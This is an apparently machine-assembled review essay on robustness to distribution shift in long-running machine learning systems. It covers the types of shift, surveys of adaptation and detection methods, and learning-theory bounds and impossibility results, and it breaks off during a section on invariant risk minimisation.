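# Robustness to distribution shift in open-ended machine learning systems: established approaches and their gaps

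## What distribution shift is, and what makes a system open-ended

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution behind a machine learning system's training examples and the distribution behind the data it encounters in use. A system is robust to shift if it continues to work acceptably despite this difference. Researchers have developed several families of methods for achieving robustness through training, monitoring and updating. In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) criticize the dominant approaches for treating robustness as something to check once, before deployment, even though environments keep changing afterwards. Whether this criticism is fair depends on the kind of change being considered and what a method is expected to do about it.

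### A century of school portraits

For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 forward-facing yearbook photographs of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. The format barely changes over that period, but smiles broaden, apart from a dip between the 1950s and the 1960s, and women's hairstyles go from finger waves in the 1930s to the winged flip in the 1960s and perms in the 1980s. The men mostly wear suits throughout.

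*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses the collection to test machine learning models. It leaves out the sparse years before 1930, keeping 33,431 small grey images. A model learns to tell whether the student is male or female from portraits taken before 1970, then classifies later ones, on which it tends to do worse.

If X is the picture and Y is the label, the portraits from before 1970 are a sample from the training distribution, P(X, Y), and the later ones are a sample from the test distribution, Q(X, Y). A 1955 portrait is in-distribution even if the model did not train on it, while a 1995 portrait is out-of-distribution (OOD).

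Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Choose a loss L(f(x), y) that says how bad it is for the model f to give its answer on x when the truth is y. What one cares about is the true risk, E[L(f(X), Y)], the expected loss over the distribution in use. Nobody knows that distribution, so ERM minimises the average loss on the n training examples instead:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

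The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why ERM works and when it stops working. If training data and future data come from the same distribution, the average training loss converges to the true risk as n grows, so minimising one comes close to minimising the other. If the future data come from a different distribution Q, the average still converges to the risk under the training distribution P. ERM also rewards any feature that helps within the training years. If a hairstyle separates the sexes well up to 1969, relying on it lowers the loss, and nothing in the procedure identifies it as a passing fashion.

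### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The usual types of shift differ in which factor moves and which one stays put.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has learned dogs from pictures of dogs on grass and is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog". The shift can cause errors because a real model has learned the right answers only in the region its training data covered. A model that had the right answer for every conceivable input would be unaffected.

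Under label shift, also called prior probability shift or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. An outbreak in January then raises the share of patients with pneumonia but doesn't change how infected lungs look.

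The effect on accuracy is easy to work out by hand. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, take the exercise electrocardiogram as a test for coronary disease. It comes out positive for about 60% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and negative for about 91% of people who do not (its specificity). Then

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

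Take 1,000 patients of whom 5% are ill. The test catches 30 of the 50 ill and clears 864 of the 950 healthy, so it is right 89.4% of the time. At a prevalence of 50% it is right 75.5% of the time, and at 90% only 63.1%. Nobody has touched the test. (At 90% prevalence one would do better by calling every patient ill and skipping the electrocardiogram.)

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now has a different right answer. Yao and colleagues mention that the phrase "neural network attack" used to appear in papers on computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning, so the same words in a title point to a different subject category. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which doctors after 2020 may label certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia, where they would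 earlier have written bacterial pneumonia.

In the electrocardiogram example, a positive result means actual disease in 26% of cases when prevalence is 5% (30 of 116 positives) and in 98% of cases when it is 90% (540 of 549). So P(Y|X) changes along with prevalence, and under a loose definition the example counts as concept shift. A careful definition therefore also names the factor that stays fixed. For problems in which the input causes the label, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* reserves "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Because the input distribution does not change in that case, detecting the shift requires new labels and cannot be done by monitoring the inputs alone.

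Real shifts usually combine more than one type. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes the portraits as consistent with both covariate and concept shift. Label shift plays little part because the two sexes stay roughly balanced throughout.

Why bother with the types at all, if they rarely occur pure? Because each is an assumption about what has not changed, and correction is impossible without one. Lipton and colleagues show how much an assumption can buy. Suppose the heart clinic no longer learns its patients' true diagnoses and knows only that 34.5% of its tests now come back positive. If the shift is pure label shift, the test's error rates still hold, so the unknown prevalence π must satisfy

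0.60π + 0.09(1 − π) = 0.345

which gives π = 50%, without a single new diagnosis. Their method does the same for any number of classes, using a table of the classifier's past confusions. But suppose the positives rose because of faulty new electrodes. The sum would still come out at 50%, it would be wrong, and the positive rate would give no hint of that. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes a related point: under that paper's assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Somebody who knows how the data arose has to decide.

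In the shifts described so far, every possible label appears in the training data, which makes the setting a closed world. Lipton and colleagues state this condition formally, requiring that any label with positive probability in use also had positive probability in training. An open world violates the condition. In an example from Tamang and colleagues, a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox and has no correct label to give it. They treat new classes as a form of concept shift (or "semantic shift"), but a new class is a different problem from a change in what existing labels mean, because reassigning the old labels cannot fix it. More broadly, an open world is any setting where kinds of situations can arise that nobody listed in advance.

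### From one test distribution to a sequence

The split at 1970 puts all later portraits into one test distribution, although a portrait from 1975 has little in common with one from 2005. Yao and colleagues therefore give every timestamp t its own distribution P_t, and treat the training and test distributions as weighted mixtures of these. Neighbouring distributions may be identical. A system in service faces the sequence P_1, P_2, P_3, ..., and the change in distribution over time is called temporal shift.

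Performance is no longer a single number. Holzinger and Colletti record it in a matrix, where entry M_ij is the score on data from period j for a model trained on all data up to period i. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores, and the entries with j > i are scores on future data. Averaging these future scores can hide a very poor result in one period, so Yao and colleagues report the worst period as well as the mean.

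Adaptation changes character too. With a single test distribution Q, one collects a sample from Q, refits the model and stops. With a sequence, the data may already come from P_6 by the time the model fits P_5, and the value of the fit depends on how far things moved in between. Any useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on the movement. Jin and Lee write such a limit for a sequence of environments E_1, E_2, ... as

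Σ d(E_t, E_{t+1}) ≤ V(T)

where d measures the distance between neighbours and V(T) caps the total change, the volatility, up to time T. They add that V(T) can be large where adversaries or new situations appear abruptly. With no limit at all, the past would carry no information about the future and there would be nothing to learn from it.

Gradual change in a sequence may follow a trend that a model could extrapolate, which is partly why Yao and colleagues confined their benchmark to gradual shifts. But a sequence isn't already divided into domains, so methods that expect training data from named domains, such as particular hospitals or cameras, have to use time windows instead. Updates also take money and labour, and they can make a model worse at what it already does well. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore treats reliability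 as a state that changes over time, and looks for policies that keep it stable under a constraint on the cumulative cost of intervening.

### Two meanings of "open-ended"

Jin and Lee call systems "open-ended" when they stay in service for a long time in surroundings that keep changing. Their examples are large language models and cybersecurity. They give no formal definition, but the idea is that the sequence P_1, P_2, ... never ends and nobody can say in advance what it will contain. We call this open-ended deployment.

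Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, mean something else, which one might call open-ended generation. Their system produces a stream of artifacts X_1, X_2, ..., which could be aircraft designs, strategies for a game or scientific papers, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss in predicting the artifact X_T from the artifacts up to time t alone. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if its output is both novel and learnable. Novelty is the condition

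∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: stop the observer's learning at any moment t, pick any later artifact, and a still later one will be harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that a longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first displays uniform random noise. The observer soon learns that every value is equally likely, and then no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the noise does not meet the novelty condition. Someone keeps switching the second to arbitrary new channels. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

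Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but could not learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering could find them novel and learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues count AdA, an agent that trains on a vast range of simulated tasks, as open-ended only for about a month of training, after which new abilities start to level off. They add, while warning that this is somewhat imprecise, that an open-ended system creates Knightian uncertainty for a learning observer, meaning uncertainty that cannot be assigned probabilities.

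Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention two other definitions of open-endedness. One stresses diversity and growing complexity, as in biological evolution, and the other describes a search without a final goal. They adopt the Hughes definition and place present systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with language models that have a memory somewhere between the two.

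The two meanings are related. The loss ℓ(t, T) has the same form as an entry in Holzinger and Colletti's matrix, since both score a model that has knowledge up to one date on data from another. An open-ended generator is therefore an endless source of distribution shift for a model frozen at time t. The machine learning system has to cope with change in open-ended deployment but produces it in open-ended generation. Some systems do both, such as the Go program AlphaGo, which trained by playing against itself, so each improvement also changed the opponent it had to learn from next.

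The Hughes definition also requires learnability, meaning that more history helps. In open-ended deployment, more history may not help, as in the example of the television with the restless viewer, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

### Four things a method can do about shift

Suppose the portrait classifier from 1969 is still in service in 2013. Ideally, it would work unchanged on the new portraits. Domain generalisation aims for this by training a model on several source domains, such as different schools or decades, so that it will work on an unseen domain without any data from it.

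Methods can also detect that the data are new. Uncertainty estimation measures how likely each prediction is to be wrong, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that do not come from the training distribution. A person can then take over the doubtful cases. Detection alone does not correct the model's errors, and a detector that monitors only inputs will miss a shift that changes the right answers but not the inputs.

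A method that adapts once needs data from the new distribution. Domain adaptation usually uses unlabelled data, while transfer learning, in Tamang and colleagues' comparison, uses labelled data to fine-tune a model already trained on something else. Given a batch of portraits from the 1970s, one could refit the 1969 classifier to them, but would have to adapt it again for the 1980s.

A system that keeps adapting has no finishing point. Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from the unlabelled inputs it receives. Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of data or tasks while trying to keep what it learned earlier. A cruder alternative is to retrain periodically on all the data so far. Success requires a sequence of models f_1, f_2, ..., where each f_t has a low loss on its own distribution P_t, and an updating process that keeps working for as long as the system runs.

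Doing well at one of these tasks is weak evidence of doing well at another, and the tasks can conflict. Tamang and colleagues want models that both generalise and reject. Such a model must accept the dog in the raincoat and refuse the fox, though both differ from anything in the training set. Holzinger and Colletti measure only how well a model maintains its performance before anyone intervenes, and leave adaptation to a separate literature. Jin and Lee's complaint is mainly about continued adaptation. It would not apply to a model that worked unchanged on all future data, but a good score on a single later test set does not show that a model will do so.

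## What the surveys of existing methods cover

Jin and Lee's complaint that machine learning neglects continued adaptation is partly a claim about what researchers work on. Literature surveys can help test this claim because their writers have to define the field's problem, sort its methods and say what is still unsolved. If the complaint is right, survey writers would mostly define their problems with a single test distribution, and they would not discuss long-term deployment.

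### One training distribution and one test distribution

Tamang and colleagues sort methods by the type of shift they address. Their covariate shift category contains transfer learning, domain adaptation and domain generalisation. Their semantic shift category contains anomaly detection, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, continual learning and open set recognition, which classifies inputs from known classes and rejects the rest. The older surveys they cite were narrower. Liu, Shen and colleagues covered OOD generalisation in 2021, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues covered domain generalisation in 2022.

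Time comes up often in the examples Tamang and colleagues give. Models of electricity demand fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads, and recommendation systems need constant updates because users' interests move on. But their formal problem has one training distribution and one test distribution, and the goal is a model f that minimises

R_cov(f) + R_sem(f)

which is the sum of its risks under covariate shift and semantic shift. There is no t in this expression. For future research they want a theory that covers both types of shift, methods that balance adaptation against detection, datasets that combine the shifts, and help from fields such as causality and cognitive science. None of this concerns how long a model has to keep coping. On the evidence of this survey alone, Jin and Lee would look right.

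Work on domain generalisation is similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) defines the problem in the usual way, with a single unseen target domain. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) groups the methods into four families, all of which are applied before deployment. Alignment makes features from different source domains more similar, meta-learning simulates the shift during training by holding out some source domains, augmentation varies the training data, and regularisation favours solutions with properties that help in other domains.

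Newer methods start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on data from across the web. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which deals with assigning a class to each part of an image, describes how this has changed researchers' aim. They used to extract general features from the source data, and now they try to preserve the general knowledge that the foundation model already has. This means the model has trained on a much wider range of data before it is applied to the target. But web data is also collected by a certain date, so it can't include portraits from the next decade.

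Surveys describe shift between a source and a target distribution even when their subject is safety. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) pairs three broad causes of shift (biased selection of training data, spurious correlations and label shift) with four safety concerns that it calls security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy (meaning wide access to AI research). In some pairings, a method for handling shift also serves a safety goal. In others, the two problems have matching definitions, so methods for either one can be applied to the other.

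Selection bias and data pruning are a pair of this matching kind. Pruning means training on a small part of a dataset and still doing well on the whole. If one treats the small part as the source and the whole as the target, both problems come down to training on one distribution for use on another. A basic remedy for selection bias weights each training example by how much more probable it is in the target:

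(1/n) Σ [P_target(xᵢ, yᵢ) / P_source(xᵢ, yᵢ)] L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A portrait of a kind that is twice as common in the target decade counts double, but the weights suit only that decade. The link to safety is also rather indirect, because pruning helps only insofar as cheaper training lets more people examine the models.

### Detection and uncertainty

The field's main term, "out-of-distribution" (OOD), means something different in OOD detection than in domain generalisation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD input as one that belongs to none of the training categories. By this definition, a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs is OOD but a dog in a raincoat is not, although a researcher in domain generalisation would say that the dog was OOD.

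Lu and colleagues sort the methods by how much access the user has to the model. Training-driven methods change how the model is trained, while training-agnostic methods work with a model that is already trained. Within the training-agnostic group, post-hoc methods compute a score from the unchanged model, and test-time methods also use the incoming inputs to improve detection. A post-hoc detector that rejects foxes will keep rejecting them unless someone retrains the model. Lu and colleagues compare their survey with six earlier ones, published between 2021 and 2024, and find that none discusses test-time adaptation separately.

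The boundaries between related tasks are partly historical. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) groups OOD detection with anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection. It gives the benchmark set-up as the main difference between open set recognition and OOD detection, which means that researchers in these two areas were working on much the same problem with different test sets.

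Lu and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from two tasks that use uncertainty estimation, both of which they assign to errors within the training distribution. In selective classification, a model abstains when its confidence is too low. Misclassification detection looks for wrong predictions. An engineer who wants a warning whenever the model is likely to be wrong would have to combine all three, because a bad prediction can come from a hard but familiar input as well as from an unfamiliar one.

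### Methods for a target that moves

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) considers a trained model, with parameters θ⁰ = θ^S, that meets a sequence of target distributions T_1, ..., T_K. At each step the model receives a batch of unlabelled inputs and updates its parameters, often with a single pass over the batch. It never resets to its original parameters and has no access to the original training data. It also receives no signal when the distribution changes.

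Continual test-time adaptation differs from ordinary test-time adaptation, which fits the model to a single target, and from domain generalisation and domain adaptation, which do not update the model once it is in use. Maharana and colleagues trace the growth of interest in continual test-time adaptation to CoTTA, a 2022 method, and criticise earlier surveys of test-time adaptation for treating the continual case only briefly.

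Without labels, the model has to learn from its own output. For example, it may treat its predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Early mistakes can then cause later ones, and the model can lose abilities it had before deployment. Much of the research that Maharana and colleagues review is about limiting these two problems.

The survey by Maharana and colleagues partly addresses Jin and Lee's complaint, since it covers a literature whose formal problem includes repeated change after deployment. But it concentrates on image recognition and considers only covariate shift, so the right answer for a given image never changes. The sequence of distributions is also finite, with K parts, whereas a system in open-ended deployment has no last distribution.

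Continual learning is an older and broader field. According to Tamang and colleagues, a continual learning method should keep earlier abilities, use them to learn new tasks faster, use new tasks to improve performance on related old ones, and scale to a large number of tasks. Ideally, it should also work without clear boundaries between tasks.

The usual experimental conditions in continual learning are easier than the field's goals suggest. According to Maharana and colleagues, a standard continual learner receives correct labels for each task, can go over the data several times, can store and replay old examples, and often knows when a task ends. A model that adapts at test time has none of these advantages. Forgetting in continual learning means getting worse at an earlier task, whereas in continual test-time adaptation it means losing the general competence that the model's developers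 checked before release.

### Agents that cause their own shifts

Surveys of AI agents (language models that plan, use tools and act over many steps) also cover shifts that the system itself causes. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's actions can alter its environment and create feedback loops. They also list four main sources of shift for agents: the software interfaces of their tools change, adversaries adapt, stored memories go out of date, and tasks run longer than those in training.

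Existing remedies fit these cases poorly. Elastic weight consolidation, a continual learning method, limits forgetting by restricting changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Syed and colleagues call its application to agents an extrapolation and note that it does not address changes in tool interfaces. Once an interface has changed, the agent's memory of the old one causes the problem. An agent can instead hand over to a person when its confidence is low, which limits the damage but does not help the agent adapt to the change. The agent might also be unsure about different things, such as the state of the world, the consequences of an action or its own reasoning. Syed and colleagues warn that even a well-calibrated probability is of little use to someone who can't tell which of these it refers to.

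*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with agents that learn during use. They can update on biased or noisy feedback and so reinforce shortcuts that help only in the short term. An agent that learns from its deployment logs may learn from attackers' prompts, and it can lose its safety constraints while keeping its skills. Operators also change the underlying model, prompts and tool rules, so the paper recommends replaying past incidents, known attacks and invented corner cases after every change. These tests are sensible, but they catch only failures that someone has already encountered or imagined.

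Qi and colleagues say that most agents are not lifelong learners. They consider agents that refine themselves from experience promising but hindered by forgetting and concept drift, and they expect that people will still have to update the agents and roll back bad changes.

Both surveys discuss "long-horizon" agents. Qi and colleagues use the term for plans that take minutes, hours or days, rather than for years of service. Syed and colleagues consider splitting long objectives into smaller ones and training the agent to reassess its course as ways to keep it to its objective, but they find no benchmark in the literature they cite that tests either idea over hours or days.

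### Attention and success

The space a topic gets depends heavily on who is writing. Tamang and colleagues give continual learning one short subsection, whereas Maharana and colleagues devote a whole survey to one neighbouring branch of it. Someone who read only Tamang and colleagues could easily conclude that the field has done little on continual learning. Survey writers also have a reason to find gaps, since a gap justifies another survey. Lu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues each include a table comparing their survey with earlier ones, and in both tables only their own survey has a full tick in every column.

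Research attention also does not mean that the methods work. Tamang and colleagues rate the generalisation capability of domain generalisation as "strong", and they take their benchmark scores from the original papers without rerunning the experiments. However, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* cites a standardised comparison in which carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the prominent domain generalisation algorithms. Similarly, the growing number of papers on continual test-time adaptation does not show what state such a model would be in after a year in service.

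### Whether the gap lies in the methods or between them

Continual learning and continual test-time adaptation both address changing data. So does much of online learning, a branch of theory in which a learner repeatedly predicts, sees the outcome and updates. The claim that long-term adaptation is unaddressed is therefore false if taken literally. A more defensible claim is that each research community assumes away a difficulty that another studies.

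The table below combines accounts from Tamang et al., Lu et al., Maharana et al. and Qi et al. Its entries on moving targets are based on how researchers define each problem, not on how well the methods perform.

| Method family | What it must know about the target | Does it change the model? | May the target move again after deployment? | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Some labelled examples | Yes, before use | No | Labels, once |
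| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled examples | Yes, before use | No | None during use |
| Domain generalisation | Nothing | No, once training ends | The definition has one unseen target | None |
| Uncertainty estimation with abstention | That it resembles the training data | No | No | Someone to take the doubtful cases |
| Post-hoc OOD detection | Nothing | No | The known classes stay fixed | Someone to take the rejected cases |
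| Test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs as they arrive | Yes, during use | No | The model's own predictions |
| Continual test-time adaptation | Unlabelled inputs, with no notice of shifts | Yes, throughout use | Yes, under covariate shift | The model's own predictions |
| Continual learning | Labelled data for each new task | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Correct labels |
| Open world recognition | Examples of each new class | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, through new classes | People who label the unknowns |
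| Self-evolving agents | Results of their own interactions | Yes: weights, memory or context | Yes | Outcomes, and people who can undo updates |

Tamang and colleagues mention a self-driving car that faces changing weather and new road signs at the same time. Continual test-time adaptation is designed to handle the weather, and open set recognition is designed to handle the signs. With adaptation alone, the car would have to classify a new sign as one it already knows, and might then train itself on the mistake. Open set recognition alone would let it reject the sign as unknown but never learn it. Each method supplies what the other lacks, so this part of the gap lies between the two literatures.

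Some researchers already combine different approaches to distribution shift. In open world recognition, the system rejects unfamiliar inputs, people label them, and the model learns them as new classes. Tamang and colleagues also describe an OOD detector that readjusts to new distributions, and a continual learner that follows a gradually changing target without labels. *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews domain adaptation, test-time adaptation and domain generalisation together, for models that combine several kinds of data. This work suggests that these approaches are converging, but Tamang and colleagues still list open world recognition under "closely related topics" rather than among their main families.

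Combining methods would not close the whole gap. For example, if the authorities gave an existing road sign a new meaning, the inputs would stay the same while their correct labels changed. Neither a detector nor unlabelled images would reveal this concept shift. A continual learner could adapt to it, but only if someone kept paying for correct labels for as long as the car was on the road.

Continual learning methods protect performance on earlier tasks, and continual test-time adaptation methods protect the original model's competence. Both goals make sense when old conditions return, as they do after snow melts. But some conditions, such as the hairstyles of the 1930s, may never return, so a system that runs for decades needs some way to decide which parts of its past are no longer worth preserving. The standard definitions of the two problems don't include this requirement.

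## What theory can guarantee about unseen distributions

How useful old data are depends on how much the world has changed since they were collected, and learning theory can quantify this. A theorist defines a distance between the training distribution and the new one, assumes that it is small in some particular sense, and derives an upper bound on the model's error on new data. In practice, it matters which assumptions are strong enough to give such a bound and whether anyone can check them before the errors happen.

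### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter. Its designers have a large collection of labelled email from existing users (the source domain S) and want the filter to work for a new user (the target domain T), whose email they have without labels. The filter h belongs to some class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and the target, then

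ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the source error, which the designers can measure. The second is half the divergence between the two domains. Take any two classifiers h and h′ in H, and compare how often they disagree on the old users' email with how often they disagree on the new user's. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

d(S, T) = 2 sup |Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′]|

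This definition ignores differences between the domains that could not affect a classifier in H. A measure that counted every difference would be larger, and nobody could estimate it accurately from a finite sample.

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains, which we can call h*:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

The proof takes three steps.

1. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*].
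2. By the definition of the divergence, Pr_T[h ≠ h*] ≤ Pr_S[h ≠ h*] + ½ d(S, T).
3. On the source, h and h* can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_S[h ≠ h*] ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Substituting each step into the one before gives the bound, with the two errors of h* adding up to λ.

Suppose the filter misclassifies 5% of the old users' email, half the divergence is 0.20, and the best joint classifier has an error of 0.01 on the source and 0.02 on the target. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.28, so the filter will misclassify at most 28% of the new user's email, and may misclassify much less.

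The designers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell old email from new. If the best such classifier still gets 40% of each kind wrong, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.40 − 0.40) = 0.40, and half of that is the 0.20 in the example. Strictly, one has to search among all the patterns of disagreement between members of H, and finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary linear classifier, which gives an underestimate. (A further term in the full theorem covers sampling error and shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow.)

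One test of this bound used classifiers that separated positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, with clothing as the target domain. When the source domain was books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound would have allowed a classifier worse than random guessing. Source domains further from clothing did produce higher errors on clothing, so on this evidence the bound is better for ranking sources than for predicting an error rate.

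### The term that needs target labels

Measuring λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes the error of h* on the target. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise express praise whatever the product. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about language that they could not confirm from the unlabelled reviews.

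The judgement can also be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose newsletters make up 30% of everyone's email, and the new user considers them spam while the old users want them. Any single classifier must misclassify each newsletter for either the new user or the old users, so λ is at least 0.30. The new user's email looks exactly as it did before, so the first two terms still add up to 0.25, but the bound has risen from 0.28 to at least 0.55. This is concept shift, and unlabelled data cannot reveal it, just as they could not reveal the road sign's new meaning.

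If the new user labels some email, the designers can minimise a weighted combination of target error and source error. Ben-David and colleagues found that, beyond a certain number of target labels, the weighting that minimises their bound gives the source data zero weight, however much of it there is. The threshold is roughly C/A², where C measures the complexity of the class H and A is the total divergence, including λ. With C = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values they chose to resemble the review data, the threshold is about 3,130 labels. Halving the divergence would quadruple it. This gives one answer to when a system should discard source data, although it again depends on λ.

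The bound also loosens over time. If half the divergence from the training data grows from zero by 0.02 a year, while the other two terms stay at 0.05 and 0.03, the bound reaches 0.28 after ten years, as in the first example. After 21 years it reaches 0.50, the error rate of random guessing. Real drift might partly reverse, which would slow this down, but λ might also grow.

### What no adaptation algorithm can do

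Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, considered three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that λ is small, and that the shift is pure covariate shift. The first two together are enough for learning to succeed. If only one of them holds, no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even under covariate shift.

Their construction can be reproduced with 2,000 points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999. The training data contain only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered ones. H is the class of threshold classifiers, which assign 1 to everything left of a cut-off and 0 to everything right of it. Covariate shift holds trivially because no point occurs in both domains, so none can change its label. The divergence is also tiny, because any stretch of the line contains almost equal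 numbers of odd and even points.

But the learner's data are the same whether the even points are all labeled 0 or all labeled 1. Whatever it answers, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. If the true labels are all 1, then λ is 0.999. By the general theorem, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a target on which the error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

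This is contrived, since real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring points, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues grant that domain adaptation works in practice. The theorem shows that real problems must have some helpful regularity that "covariate shift" does not describe, and that nobody can derive a guarantee until someone has written that regularity down. It does not predict that adaptation will fail on the next problem. The researchers wanted assumptions that an expert in the subject, such as a doctor or a linguist, could judge for a particular task, and thought that very few of those in use qualified.

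The same paper criticizes reweighting the training examples to match the target. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. The best threshold classifier predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it misclassifies the 10% of inputs above 0.9. Now suppose all target inputs lie above 0.9. If their labels are still 1, this classifier is always wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and is always right. If their labels have changed to 0, the original classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. Reweighting is the right choice in the first case because covariate shift holds, but the learner has the same data in both cases and so cannot tell whether it holds.

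Another popular strategy is to align the domains by learning features that have the same distribution in the source and the target, which drives the divergence towards zero. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which a classifier using such features has a small source error but still fails on the target. For example, suppose both domains contain equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and the alignment matches source dogs with target cats and source cats with target dogs. The feature distributions are then identical, but a classifier that labels every source picture correctly gets every target picture wrong. The divergence is zero, but λ for the new features is 1.

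Unlabelled data from the target domain can provably help a learner that already has a strong reason to believe the source and target domains are related. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, it also describes settings where most of that data can be unlabelled target examples, which are usually easy to collect, and the learner needs only as many labels as ordinary learning would.

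### Preparing for the worst in a chosen set

A designer with no data from the target can instead list the distributions that seem possible and prepare for the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss of ERM with

min_f max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[L(f(X), Y)]

where U is the chosen set. It might contain every distribution within some distance of the training data. In the version called GroupDRO, the training data come in known groups g, such as hospitals or types of patient, and the aim is

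min_f max_g E[L(f(X), Y) | group g]

Suppose that 95% of a set of pet photographs were taken outdoors and 5% indoors. Model A is wrong on 2% of the outdoor photographs and 40% of the indoor ones, an average error of 3.9%. Model B is wrong on 6% of both. ERM selects for low average error and so favors A, while GroupDRO selects for low error on the worst group and so favors B. If half the photographs after deployment are indoor ones, A's overall error rises to 21% and B's stays at 6%.

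The expected loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. A GroupDRO guarantee therefore covers every change in the proportions of the groups. The exercise electrocardiogram, for example, misclassifies 40% of ill patients and 9% of healthy ones. As long as those rates hold, its overall error cannot exceed 40% at any prevalence. But the guarantee does not cover changes within a group, such as indoor pictures from a new kind of camera, or new groups, such as pictures taken underwater.

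A designer cannot simply make U as large as possible. If U contained every possible distribution, it would include, for any classifier, one on which that classifier is always wrong, so the procedure would give no basis for preferring one model to another. The designer therefore has to choose which distributions to leave out, and can tell whether that choice was right only when the new data arrive.

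### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is more ambitious. It aims to protect a model against shifts larger than any in its training data, by using only those features whose relationship to the label never changes. For a picture of a dog, the shape of the animal would be an invariant feature and the background an environmental one. IRM looks for a feature map Φ and a classifier β on top of it that solve

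min_{Φ, β} Σ_e R_e(Φ, β), such that β ∈ argmin_{β′} R_e(Φ, β′) for every training domain e

where R_e is the risk in domain e. The constraint means that a single classifier must be the best possible one in every training domain at once. If the features included the background, the hope is that the best classifier would differ between a domain full of lawns and one full of living rooms, and the constraint would rule such features out.

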